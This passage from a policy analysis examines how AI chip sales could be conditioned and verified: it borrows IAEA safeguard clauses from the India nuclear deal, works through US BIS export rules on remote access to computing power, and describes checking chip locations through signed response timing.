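A trained model remains after the computation ends, and the terms could cover it. The drafter could borrow the nuclear rule on produced material and cover any model made "in or by the use of" transferred chips. The nuclear agreement with India also covers "subsequent generations" of fissionable material, and a chip contract could similarly cover any model the buyer adapts from a covered one.

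But models are much easier to copy than plutonium is to steal, and copying a model leaves the original in place, whereas removing plutonium reduces the stock. The rule of shares also doesn't work for models, because nobody can put a fifth of a model under safeguards as a state can with its plutonium.

The drafter might adopt the 30% rule anyway, so that the terms cover a whole model if transferred chips did at least 30% of the computing. The terms would then cover a model trained in a joint run using the buyer's entire site, because transferred chips would do 37.5% of the computing. If the buyer used only 4,285 transferred chips along with its other 10,000, the share would be just under 30% and the model would not be covered. To calculate the share, the inspector would also have to know how much computing the other chips did. The nuclear rule has a similar requirement, since working out the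 proportion of safeguarded fuel means knowing what else is in the reactor.

A better rule might cover any model that used more than, say, 100,000 chip-hours on the transferred chips. The inspector could count those hours without seeing the rest of the site. All 6,000 chips together would reach that total in about 17 hours, so the rule would cover serious training but exempt small experiments. The buyer might reasonably object that a small contribution from the vendor's chips would bring a very large model under the vendor's terms.

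### The clauses a drafter has to settle

**Inventory.** The IAEA agreement requires India to report supplied items within four weeks of their arrival, and the IAEA sends India a copy of its inventory every year. A chip contract could adopt the yearly exchange, but four weeks is too long to wait for the first report. In that time, 6,000 chips can do about 4 million chip-hours of work, or 6% of what a 10^26-operation run needs in the running example. The vendor could instead register serial numbers before shipping and have the buyer confirm them within days. The inventory should also state how the parties calculate H100-equivalents.

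**Duration.** India accepted safeguards on its civilian facilities "in perpetuity", but the Ministry of External Affairs tied this to assured fuel supplies and reserved a right to "corrective measures" if foreign fuel stopped. Chip buyers may want a similar bargain, with guaranteed service and replacements for as long as the conditions last. Conditions on hardware would naturally end when the chip is returned or destroyed, because a fixed term of three years could release chips that still work. A cloud customer may still have a model it trained after the rental ends, so any term covering that model has to say that it outlasts the rental. A permanent duty on models would probably be excessive, because a model may be obsolete within a few years, whereas stored plutonium stays usable for centuries.

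**Spare parts and replacements.** If 5% of the transferred chips fail each year, 300 will leave their racks for innocent reasons. India's agreement suspends safeguards on parts that leave a listed facility for repair. Copying that provision would be risky because a repaired chip is as useful as a new one. The vendor could require the buyer to return a failed chip before it sends a replacement, and apply the same conditions to the replacement. If the buyer wants to substitute a chip from its own stock, the drafter needs an equivalent of the IAEA's test of quantity and quality. About 395 Ascend 910Cs have the same total TPP as 300 H100s, but that alone doesn't make them an equal substitute.

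**Mixed clusters.** The drafter can ban commingling altogether, which is simplest to check if the transferred chips have their own network. If the buyer needs mixed clusters, the contract could require notice, as the IAEA rules do for blending programmes. A state must announce such a programme early enough for inspectors to check that the state follows it. India offered its Tarapur reprocessing plant for safeguards in "campaign" mode, and a chip contract could likewise open the untransferred machines to inspection for the length of a joint job. The wash-out would be hard to replicate, though, because a copy of the model could remain on those machines after the job ended.

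**Outputs.** The text should list the outputs it covers: model weights, models adapted from them, and perhaps generated text that the buyer uses for training. It should also say whether these may leave the transferred cluster. A ban on export from the cluster is easier to check than a ban on misuse elsewhere, but it would make the chips useless to a buyer who wants to move a finished model off the cluster. If models may leave, the buyer could at least keep a register of which ones left and where they went.

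**Access rights.** The IAEA limits routine inspections according to how much nuclear material a facility holds. A reactor with up to 1 effective kilogram gets none, one with 4 gets at most one a year, and one with more than 60 can be inspected at any time. Inspectors may not operate the plant or direct its staff. A chip contract could similarly tie the number of visits to the number of H100-equivalents, and allow extra visits when a report looks wrong. Inspectors limited to the room with the transferred servers should at least be allowed to follow the cables out of it, because a ban on joint clusters would otherwise be difficult to enforce.

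**Confidentiality.** When India regards design information as sensitive, it can require the IAEA to examine it on Indian premises and take no copy away. The same would work for job logs. The inspector would read them on site and report only whether the buyer had kept to the terms. IAEA staff must also protect commercial secrets, and the agency may publish summarised lists of safeguarded items only if its board agrees. An independent inspector would probably be more acceptable than one employed by a chip vendor, because the buyer's other machines may come from the vendor's competitors.

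**Remedies.** Under its agreement with India, the IAEA may not draw conclusions about a problem until India has had a chance to explain. If the IAEA's board then finds a breach, it calls on India to fix it and can take further measures if India doesn't. A chip contract could follow the same order, ending with suspended deliveries or support, but it needs deadlines because the chips keep running during a dispute. The contract should also specify what happens when a check is inconclusive, for instance because the buyer turned an inspector away or a chip stopped responding. If only proven misuse counts as a breach, refusing inspection may be the buyer's safest choice.

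### Narrow or wide

The best argument for narrow scope is that a supplier can get a buyer to agree to it. India would not accept safeguards on its breeder reactors, and a demand for full coverage would quite possibly have left the share of its thermal capacity under safeguards at 19%. Narrow terms are also less intrusive.

Nuclear trade gives mixed support to the supporters' argument that narrow terms may widen later. Suppliers took 24 years to move from the 1968 rules to the common demand of 1992, and even then they exempted existing contracts. India's later deal moved back towards divided coverage. A chip supplier that hopes to widen the scope should probably put that in the original contract, for example by making the next delivery depend on broader checks.

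The first argument for a wide scope is that even perfect checks on the 6,000 chips would not prevent displacement. The second is that clean reports could give false assurance. After a year of them, an official who sees only the headline may approve another 6,000 chips because the buyer has "passed verification". The reports would be accurate but would not cover the rest of the site. This risk seems greater than in the nuclear case, where India openly listed the reactors it would keep outside safeguards.

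Wide legal coverage doesn't guarantee that inspectors will find everything. Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards before the IAEA found it in breach in 1991. The IAEA then sought more information from states and wider access to suspect locations. Without similar powers for inspectors, a chip contract covering "all compute" would provide little more assurance than the buyer's word.

Buyers have long objected to supplier controls. Strulak recalls that some developing countries called the nuclear suppliers a cartel and accused them of political and commercial discrimination. A Chinese commentary, Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), makes similar complaints about a draft US chip rule. It says that for purchases of more than 1,000 Nvidia GB300s, a threshold the invented buyer's 6,000 H100-equivalents would exceed, applicants would have had to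 disclose a data centre's purpose, business model and tenants, and the architecture of its models.

The commentary calls this "one-way transparency". It predicts that American officials will claim a right to enter foreign data centres and read operating logs, which it says would infringe the host country's sovereignty and turn the site into a US "enclave". It adds that cloud providers might lose their chip supply if they withheld customer information, and lose their customers' trust if they shared it.

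Fudan University's account relies on leaks about a rule that the US government withdrew in March 2026, and parts of it are guesses about what officials might demand. Still, its objections would apply to many real terms. Because they are objections to conditions on American chips, narrowing the scope to those chips would not resolve them. A buyer might object less to a count of every accelerator in the building than to a list of its customers on the 6,000, even though the count has the wider scope.

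Suppliers can sometimes get wider terms. The same commentary reports that the United Arab Emirates accepted the removal of Huawei equipment as part of its arrangement with the United States, a condition that went beyond the American chips. But in 1992, 27 nuclear supplier countries applied the same rule, whereas an American chip vendor can't stop Huawei from selling without conditions.

As a compromise between the two scopes, the vendor could limit inspections to the transferred chips but require the buyer to declare its total untransferred capacity every year. If the declared figure rose above an agreed level, the next delivery would require facility-scoped verification. The hypothetical buyer would have to disclose its other 10,000 H100-equivalents but wouldn't have to let anyone inspect them. The vendor couldn't confirm the figure by inspecting the transferred racks, but it could use the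 figure to estimate how long a forbidden training run would take. It could also stop deliveries if other evidence showed that the buyer had lied.

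## How United States export rules set the scope

If the 6,000 transferred chips are American, US export rules apply to them whatever the contract between vendor and buyer says. Since 2024 those rules have used several units: the approved data centre, the customer's yearly total, the individual sale, and now the amount of computing power a data centre provides to companies from certain countries. The choice of unit affects how much BIS learns about the buyer's other 10,000 H100-equivalents.

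### From approved buildings to individual sales

In October 2024, BIS created a way to approve foreign data centres in advance, so that suppliers could ship controlled equipment to them without applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) presents the programme as a way to make these exports quick and reliable. Because the approval applied to a data centre, BIS could in principle ask about everything in the building before any American chips arrived.

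BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled exports of the weights (parameters) of certain advanced closed models. Small orders would have been exempt up to a yearly limit. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, a customer using the exemption would have had to sign a certification and tell BIS when it reached the limit. Any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, would have needed advance notice. BIS could have used these reports to estimate how much American computing power a customer was adding, but the reports would not have covered the customer's Huawei servers.

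BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. It withdrew the programme for approved data centres at the same time, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The decision not to enforce left it uncertain whether suppliers could sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' facilities outside China. About a year later, the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, said it would enforce licence requirements for those sales. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that this guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, or suppliers to stop servicing them.

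In January 2026, BIS published terms for sales to China and Macau themselves. It now considers applications to export a chip case by case, rather than presuming refusal, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter meets further conditions. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both chip limits, but the GB300's TPP of 60,000 is far too high.

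The law firm Pillsbury describes several of these conditions. A laboratory in the United States, not controlled by a company from China or certain other countries, has to test a sample from the batch. The recipient needs physical security and a way of screening out unauthorised remote users. Shipments of the product to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of the volume that customers in the United States have received for use there. If the invented buyer were Chinese and wanted 6,000 H200s, the vendor would need to have supplied at least 12,000 to customers in the United States for use there, and more if it had other Chinese customers. The cap limits total shipments but not how many chips one buyer may have. None of these conditions covers the machines the buyer already owns.

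According to the Fudan University commentary, the draft rule that the government withdrew in March 2026 would have set requirements by order size, with extra disclosures for orders above 1,000 GB300s. A thousand GB300s have a TPP of 60 million, or about 3,800 H100-equivalents on BIS's measure. Under a threshold on orders, two orders of 900 chips get less scrutiny than one of 1,800 unless somebody adds them up. Such a threshold also ignores chips the buyer already has.

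### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds companies immediately while BIS is still collecting comments. BIS's aim, according to its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, following an executive order.)

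Data centres in Southeast Asia rented computing power to Chinese companies on a scale large enough to show up in trade figures. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on exports to China, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The main provision is the new section 744.24 of the US export regulations. It requires a supplier to get a licence before sending covered chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under US arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A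 Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Germany is therefore restricted too.

The licence requirement also covers related software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory as a separate product, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. BIS will decide applications case by case. It can also notify a company in writing that it needs a licence for specified items.

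Whether a vendor needs a licence to supply a buyer with mixed hardware can depend on what the vendor has to know. BIS describes the control as applying to chips "destined for use in data centers" that give restricted companies this much access, and doesn't say that those companies must use the new chips themselves. Suppose a Chinese company already rents 1,000 older H100s at the hypothetical buyer's site. On BIS's wording, the vendor would need a licence for all 6,000 new chips, even if only a hospital group will use them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the requirement more narrowly, as covering items that the supplier knows "will be used to provide remote access". On that reading, the hospital group's chips would need no licence under this section. BIS's description seems to favour the wider reading.

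If the wider reading is right, the buyer can't remove the licence requirement by moving the Chinese customer to other American chips in the same building. The rule would then cover more than checks on the transferred chips alone could. But it applies only to computing for restricted companies, so if the buyer has its headquarters elsewhere, section 744.24 doesn't count the computing it does for itself. Such a buyer could still use displacement to free chips for its own missile project, though other US rules on weapons work might apply.

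### What counts towards 12 million

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them total just under 12 million and 758 total just over. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s or H200s. That many chips would be an eighth of the hypothetical buyer's transferred chips and under 5% of all the chips at its site.

Customers reach the threshold with fewer chips when the chips are newer. Two hundred GB300s total exactly 12 million, so a customer with three of the usual 72-chip racks exceeds the threshold. For 8-bit training, those 200 chips are equivalent to only about 500 H100s.

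WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted orders more than twice as large. The threshold is also low compared with what the largest training runs need. At the speed assumed for the joint run, 757 H100s would take about ten and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. They could match the computing used to train Covenant-72B over the ordinary internet in about 18 days. An order under the threshold is therefore large enough for useful work, including adapting existing models, but too small for a run near the limit in the example.

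As WilmerHale explains, BIS applies the threshold to the computing power that restricted companies can access at the data centre. The hypothetical buyer can therefore run 16,000 H100-equivalents and have a count of zero if none of its customers is restricted or working for a restricted company.

It is less clear whether a Huawei chip counts toward aggregate TPP when a Chinese customer rents it. WilmerHale defines aggregate TPP as "the sum of all of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group". This could include every chip that fits the technical description on the US control list, whoever made it, or only chips subject to US export regulations, since the licence requirement applies to those. The law firms' summaries don't settle the question, so an operator with mixed hardware should check the rule's own definition, and ask BIS if necessary, before relying on the narrower reading.

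Older American chips are a simpler case. The hypothetical buyer's contract with its vendor doesn't cover the Nvidia chips it bought years ago, so those chips count as untransferred compute under that contract. They are still subject to US export rules. The older H100s in the table come from those earlier purchases. The 660 Ascend 910Cs have about the same combined TPP as 500 H100s.

| What restricted companies can use | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold in section 744.24? |
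|---|---|---|
| 700 transferred H100s | 11.1 million | No |
| 800 transferred H100s | 12.7 million | Yes |
| 500 transferred and 500 older H100s | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 transferred H100s and 660 Ascend 910Cs | 7.9 million, or 15.9 million if the Ascends count | Depends on the definition |
| 500 H100s at each of two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s at each of two unconnected sites | 7.9 million at each | No |

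If Huawei chips count towards the threshold, a data centre that rents 1,000 H100-equivalents of them to a Chinese company has crossed it without using any American chips for that customer. On the wider reading of the licence requirement, its suppliers would then need a licence to send it any covered American chips. This would give the US government some influence over how the buyer uses machines from other countries, an effect close to that of a facility-scoped condition. If Huawei chips don't count, the same customer could rent any number of them, plus 757 H100s, and the suppliers would need no licence under section 744.24.

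The summaries also differ on whether to add customers together. WilmerHale refers to access by "companies", whereas the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refers to access by "a company". If two unrelated Chinese customers rent 500 H100s each, their combined total exceeds the threshold, though neither customer exceeds it alone. The difference may only be loose drafting by the lawyers, but an operator would be safer counting the combined total.

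### Linked data centres

BIS counts a customer's access to chips across linked data centres as well as at a single site, because an operator could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". Holland & Knight adds that the connection can be physical or digital, so the sites don't need dedicated fibre.

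Many large cloud operators run their sites this way, moving jobs to wherever there is room. Morrison Foerster advises them to work out whether BIS would treat their sites as one, and to consider keeping restricted customers' computing separate from the rest. Suppose the buyer opens a second site and gives a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each. The count is 15.8 million if the buyer's software schedules jobs across both sites, but probably 7.9 million at each if the sites share only an owner.

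The definition is less certain when the customer connects the sites. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo let a customer split one training run between two sites over an ordinary business line. The operator might see two separate rentals and some internet traffic. The customer would be using the sites as one pool for its own job, but the operator's facilities would not be sharing workloads in the usual sense. BIS may well treat the sites as linked if the operator knows about the arrangement. But if two unrelated companies own the sites, neither has an easy way to find out, and a rule that measures access by data centre does not clearly require combining what one customer rents at several of them.

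### When the data centre won't answer

A supplier can't avoid asking who the data centre's customers are. Jones Day points out that "knowledge" under the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. A note to section 744.24 also requires the supplier to obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers, and to be able to produce it. According to Holland & Knight, this information includes whether people or companies in the restricted places directly or indirectly own or control "any data center customers".

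Taken literally, "any" covers the customers on all of the buyer's machines. The vendor of the 6,000 chips would have to ask about companies that rent only the other 10,000, even though nobody has to inspect those other chips. Because control is mentioned, the vendor would also have to ask about more than where a customer is headquartered. Holland & Knight thinks BIS is taking an expansive view of who a company's ultimate parent is.

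The supplier may also have to look past its immediate customers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS states in the rule's preamble that the requirement extends to a data centre whose unrestricted customer is training models for a restricted company, helping to train them, or providing models to one. This partly addresses the problem of copied results, because the rule would still cover the computing if a Chinese company never logged in but hired a Singaporean developer to train a model and send it over. However, BIS has also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's direct control on model weights, so the remaining control depends on the supplier having reason to know, when it ships or transfers the chips, who will get the model.

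If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, WilmerHale and Holland & Knight say BIS will presume the supplier has the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. National Law Review and Jones Day describe the refusal as a red flag or warning sign that the supplier must resolve. The practical effect may be much the same, since a supplier that can't resolve the doubt would need a licence to go ahead safely.

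Either way, a buyer that doesn't answer puts the shipment at risk. It may have an innocent reason for refusing, such as a confidentiality clause in its customers' contracts, but the vendor still can't safely treat silence as evidence that nothing is wrong. By contrast, a private contract under which only proven misuse is a breach gives the buyer a reason to stay silent. The presumption mainly affects buyers that still want something from the supplier, and has much less effect on one that already has all its chips.

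### Change of use after delivery

For chips already in place, BIS states in the rule that a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" is an in-country transfer. If the data centre starts giving restricted companies access above the threshold, whoever makes the change, such as its owner or operator, must get a licence, even though no chip has moved.

Suppose the vendor delivers the 6,000 chips in January 2027, when the invented buyer has no restricted customers. The vendor has asked the right questions, received honest answers and needs no licence under section 744.24. A year later the buyer rents 700 of the chips, still below the threshold, to a Chinese-owned company. In March that customer asks for 100 more. The buyer now needs a licence before it agrees, but the vendor may never learn of the request.

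This applies to whoever has the hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, they need not have been a party to the original sale, so a company that bought the site second-hand would have the same duty. WilmerHale adds that there is no exception for data centres run by American companies.

When a supplier ships without a licence because none is necessary, BIS requires it to tell the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require one, and that the party making the change must apply. The recipient must also follow BIS's guidance on customer checks. The notice makes it harder for the recipient to claim ignorance in a later prosecution. But BIS can't tell from the notice when the use changes, so somebody still has to find out who is logging in.

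### American chips inside foreign products

Under the *de minimis* rule, US export controls usually don't cover a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. A foreign manufacturer could otherwise use this exemption by putting American accelerators into a much more expensive system, but a second note to section 744.24 closes the gap. Holland & Knight reports that companies re-exporting or transferring a product can't rely on *de minimis* if they have reason to know, "at any point in the chain" of its development, production or use, that it will end up in a restricted use.

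The note also mentions "commingling" American items with foreign ones. In the export rules, this refers to combining goods in a product, not running a job on two makes of chip. Morrison Foerster calls the rule a "see-through" provision, meaning that the American items stay controlled after they become part of something else. Holland & Knight describes the control as reaching the foreign-made product itself. A foreign-built server containing eight H100s would therefore be covered, however much of its value came from elsewhere. A separate Ascend server on the next rack contains no American accelerator, and sharing a network with the H100s probably would not make the two servers one foreign-made product.

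### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement doesn't apply to computing that restricted companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products an online shop displays. BIS exempts this use on the grounds that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on information such as users' past behaviour. According to WilmerHale, a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS.

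Counting chips and identifying customers is enough to check most of section 744.24, but this exception depends on what the chips compute. If a Chinese video company rents 2,000 H100s to rank videos and trains a chatbot on them at night, the exception no longer applies. BIS would have to learn of the training from the report or the operator's logs.

The exception also allows displacement. A Chinese retailer might use 5,000 H100-equivalents of its own chips in China for recommender work. If it rents 5,000 H100s abroad and moves that work onto them, it can use the chips in China for anything else while using the rented chips only as the exception permits. Latency, or laws about where customer data may go, could make the move impractical for some retailers.

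### Ninety days for existing arrangements

Some data centres were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies before 19 November 2026. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days (by 17 February 2027) or "face future export restrictions". Under this wording, applying by the deadline isn't enough, so operators depend on how quickly BIS decides. Avellar found that the agency was struggling even with its existing verification work.

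WilmerHale notes that the provision doesn't specify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. Nor does BIS specifically define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, although it appears to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), thinks that important questions remain about which arrangements qualify, and warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

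The threat of future supply restrictions is strong leverage against an operator that plans to buy another 6,000 American chips next year, but weaker against one that expects to switch to Huawei. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### Countries where the chips themselves need a licence

Separately from section 744.24, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these five countries. The requirement doesn't depend on who the buyer's customers are, so if the invented buyer's site were in Malaysia, the vendor would need a licence for the 6,000 chips even if the weather service were the only user.

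Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the products. BIS may add more countries. It also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and a downgrade in the country's export-control status.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule creates a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists the UAE as a further destination with a new requirement and an exception for certain preapproved entities. BIS names only the five countries in its summary of the rule, and WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster give the same five. Part of the explanation may be that the rule also restores older licence requirements for several country groups, including D:4, which contains the UAE. If so, the firms could be describing the same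 obligation in different ways, though that doesn't account for the exception. A supplier shipping to Abu Dhabi should probably assume it needs a licence unless it can show that an exception applies.

The host country can sometimes ask for more information than the exporter can. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Power figures for a whole data centre would include its Huawei machines as well as its American ones.

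### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", but for years it advised companies that selling cloud services was not exporting. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that advice to a January 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

WilmerHale doubts that BIS could restrict access to chips through the cloud without Congress. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have let it do so, and Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority. Both facts suggest that BIS lacks this authority now, since the bill has not become law. WilmerHale also sees signs of a split within the government, because BIS made the unusual announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

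BIS's best reply is probably that section 744.24 regulates hardware. The licence covers the export or transfer of a chip, and governments have long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with the goods. This argument works well when a vendor ships 6,000 new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, but it is less convincing when a foreign operator that has owned its chips for three years accepts a new customer. BIS has to call that a transfer of the chips, although the operator keeps them and the customer only sends in jobs. The definition of a transfer gives BIS some support, but a court could still find that this reading comes too close to licensing the service itself.

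### The dispute over earlier sales

BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023, section 744.23 has required a licence for advanced chips that are "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted place. Many companies took this to mean chips that such an entity would receive. BIS now says the requirement "is not, and has never been limited only to" those cases. In BIS's view, a licence was also required if such an entity bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the exclusive or primary remote user of the data centre, with more than 50% of the total compute. BIS advises companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

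This older test has no minimum size. A site with only 500 H100s is below the threshold in section 744.24, but if a Chinese company rents all of them, the original export needed a licence on BIS's reading. At a larger site, other chips reduce the customer's share. If a Chinese company uses 4,000 of the hypothetical buyer's transferred chips, it has two-thirds of those chips but only a quarter of the site's 16,000 H100-equivalents. BIS refers to the data centre's computing capacity, so the smaller share seems to be relevant. The customer would then be below the older test's 50% limit, although its 4,000 chips are more than five times the new threshold. To calculate the share, an inspector needs to know the capacity of machines that the vendor didn't supply.

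The National Law Review's article on the "new toaster" harshly criticizes this reinterpretation. It points out that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and that in 2025 BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited such services. Companies had reason to think that renting to Chinese customers was lawful, at least as BIS was enforcing the rules. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable".

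The old cloud advice doesn't completely contradict BIS, because it concerned the provider's service, whereas section 744.23 concerns the supplier that shipped the chips. The phrase "for an entity" naturally describes a sale in which a Chinese company paid for the chips through an intermediary. It fits much less well if an independent cloud provider bought the chips and later found a large Chinese customer. Penalising the supplier in that case would be hard to justify unless it knew, when it shipped the chips, that the provider planned to serve such a customer.

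BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before the deadline for existing arrangements. Companies have to comply in the meantime, but Morrison Foerster suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

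## Confirming that the transferred chips are where they should be

Someone has to confirm that the hypothetical buyer's 6,000 transferred chips are still at the site, whatever rules cover them. This work starts before the vendor ships the chips, because an inspector needs a list of what to look for. After delivery, the vendor confirms that the buyer has installed the listed chips, checks on them at intervals, and investigates any that are missing.

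### Listing the chips before shipment

Every accelerator has a serial number. Recent AI chips also have a cryptographic identity, which consists of a secret key stored inside the chip and a matching public key that the vendor can share. The chip signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this particular chip signed it. A smuggler can copy a serial number onto a sticker for another machine, but faking the signature is much harder because it requires extracting the secret key from the chip.

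A registry would hold both identifiers for each chip, along with its server, its site and the company responsible for it. BIS doesn't have such a registry. Avellar explains that BIS has licence applications and export filings, which give the total shipped over time but not what is in a building today, and that its general record-keeping rules don't require companies to keep inventory logs.

The difference grows as chips fail. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. That is far below the 5% rate assumed earlier to illustrate a contract's terms on spare parts. At 0.45%, the hypothetical buyer would replace 27 of its transferred chips a year, so after three years about 80 chips on the original list would be gone for legitimate reasons. Unless the buyer reports each replacement, an inspector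 can't tell those 80 from 80 stolen ones. Someone also has to update the entries when chips are resold.

Serial numbers can be useful even without an inspection. In November 2026, Bloomberg traced a rack of GB300s to a data centre in Shanghai, although the United States has never authorised exports of Blackwell chips to China. Thomas describes in *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle* how reporters found the rack in Chinese regulatory filings, where a company had listed it as collateral for a $14 million loan. They identified the machine by entering a serial number from the filings into a public warranty database. Bloomberg couldn't establish how the rack had reached China. With a registry of each chip's owner and approved site, investigators would at least have known where to start asking.

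An auditor can also take a random sample of chips and compare their invoices with the air waybills and the warehouse's receiving reports. Avellar rates this check as cheap but weak, since people can forge documents. It also becomes impractical once chips pass through resellers, many of them small firms in different countries. Avellar expects it to work only against actors of low to moderate sophistication.

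### Confirming installation

The location check described below works only when a chip has power and a network connection, so, as Avellar points out, it can't detect diversion during shipping or storage. The vendor can partly close this gap by setting a deadline in the contract, such as two weeks from delivery, for the buyer to install the chips and have each one sign a first message. The vendor can then compare the signatures with the registry and follow up on any that are missing. Two weeks is still long enough to ship a server to another country, but the vendor would find out that month instead of at the next annual inspection.

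A visit can confirm the same thing when the chips can't sign a message or the buyer doesn't want them connected to the internet. The inspector needs to do more than read labels. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection.

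Avellar therefore wants inspectors to check the identity of the people showing them round, look for tampered labels, and test that the machines work. Inspectors can read serial numbers as a quick first check. For stronger evidence, they can have a running chip sign a message, which a replica with a sticker couldn't do.

### Turning a response time into a distance

Once the chips are running, the vendor can check their location remotely by measuring how long each one takes to respond to a message. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared this method with alternatives such as GPS. It concluded that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and still precise enough to help enforce export controls. The check works as follows:

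1. The vendor, or another trusted party, runs a "landmark" server at a known place.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks the signature against the public key in the registry.
5. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

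The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The landmark has to time the reply because the buyer controls the machine that holds the chip.

The last step depends on the speed of light. If t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, then:

greatest possible distance = v × t / 2

Light in a vacuum travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If a reply arrives 2 ms after the landmark sends a request, the signal has travelled at most about 600 km there and back, so the chip is within about 300 km of the landmark. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the signal went by fibre the whole way, the chip is within about 200 km. The 300 km figure is safer to rely on because part of the route might be a faster radio link.

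Suppose the buyer's site is in southern Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. Even at the full speed of light, a signal would take about 13 ms to get there and back, so a valid reply in 5 ms rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Avellar's co-author Grunewald also describes the method as ruling out that a chip is further away than it should be, in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

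A slow reply shows much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 30 ms, the chip could be in China, or it could be next door to the landmark on a congested network. Delays can only make a chip look further away, so the landmark can send many messages and use the fastest reply, which gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance.

This also means that a smuggler can't make a distant chip pass by slowing down its traffic. That only makes the result inconclusive, and the contract can treat a chip whose results stay inconclusive as having failed. Speeding up the traffic is a more serious threat to systems that estimate distance from typical internet delays. Those delays are much longer than the speed of light requires, so a chip on an unusually direct line can appear closer than it is. Avellar warns that someone could use private fibre to do this. A faster line can't defeat a limit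 calculated from the speed of light, but that limit confines the chip to a larger area.

### What limits the precision

Every 0.1 ms of delay that the verifier can't account for adds 15 km to the limit. Network equipment, indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to produce the signature all add delay. If signing takes 1 ms of the 2 ms in the example, the signal travelled for only 1 ms and the chip is within 150 km. But the verifier can subtract the signing time only if it knows that no chip with the same key could sign faster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting the response time into a distance as one of the main technical difficulties.

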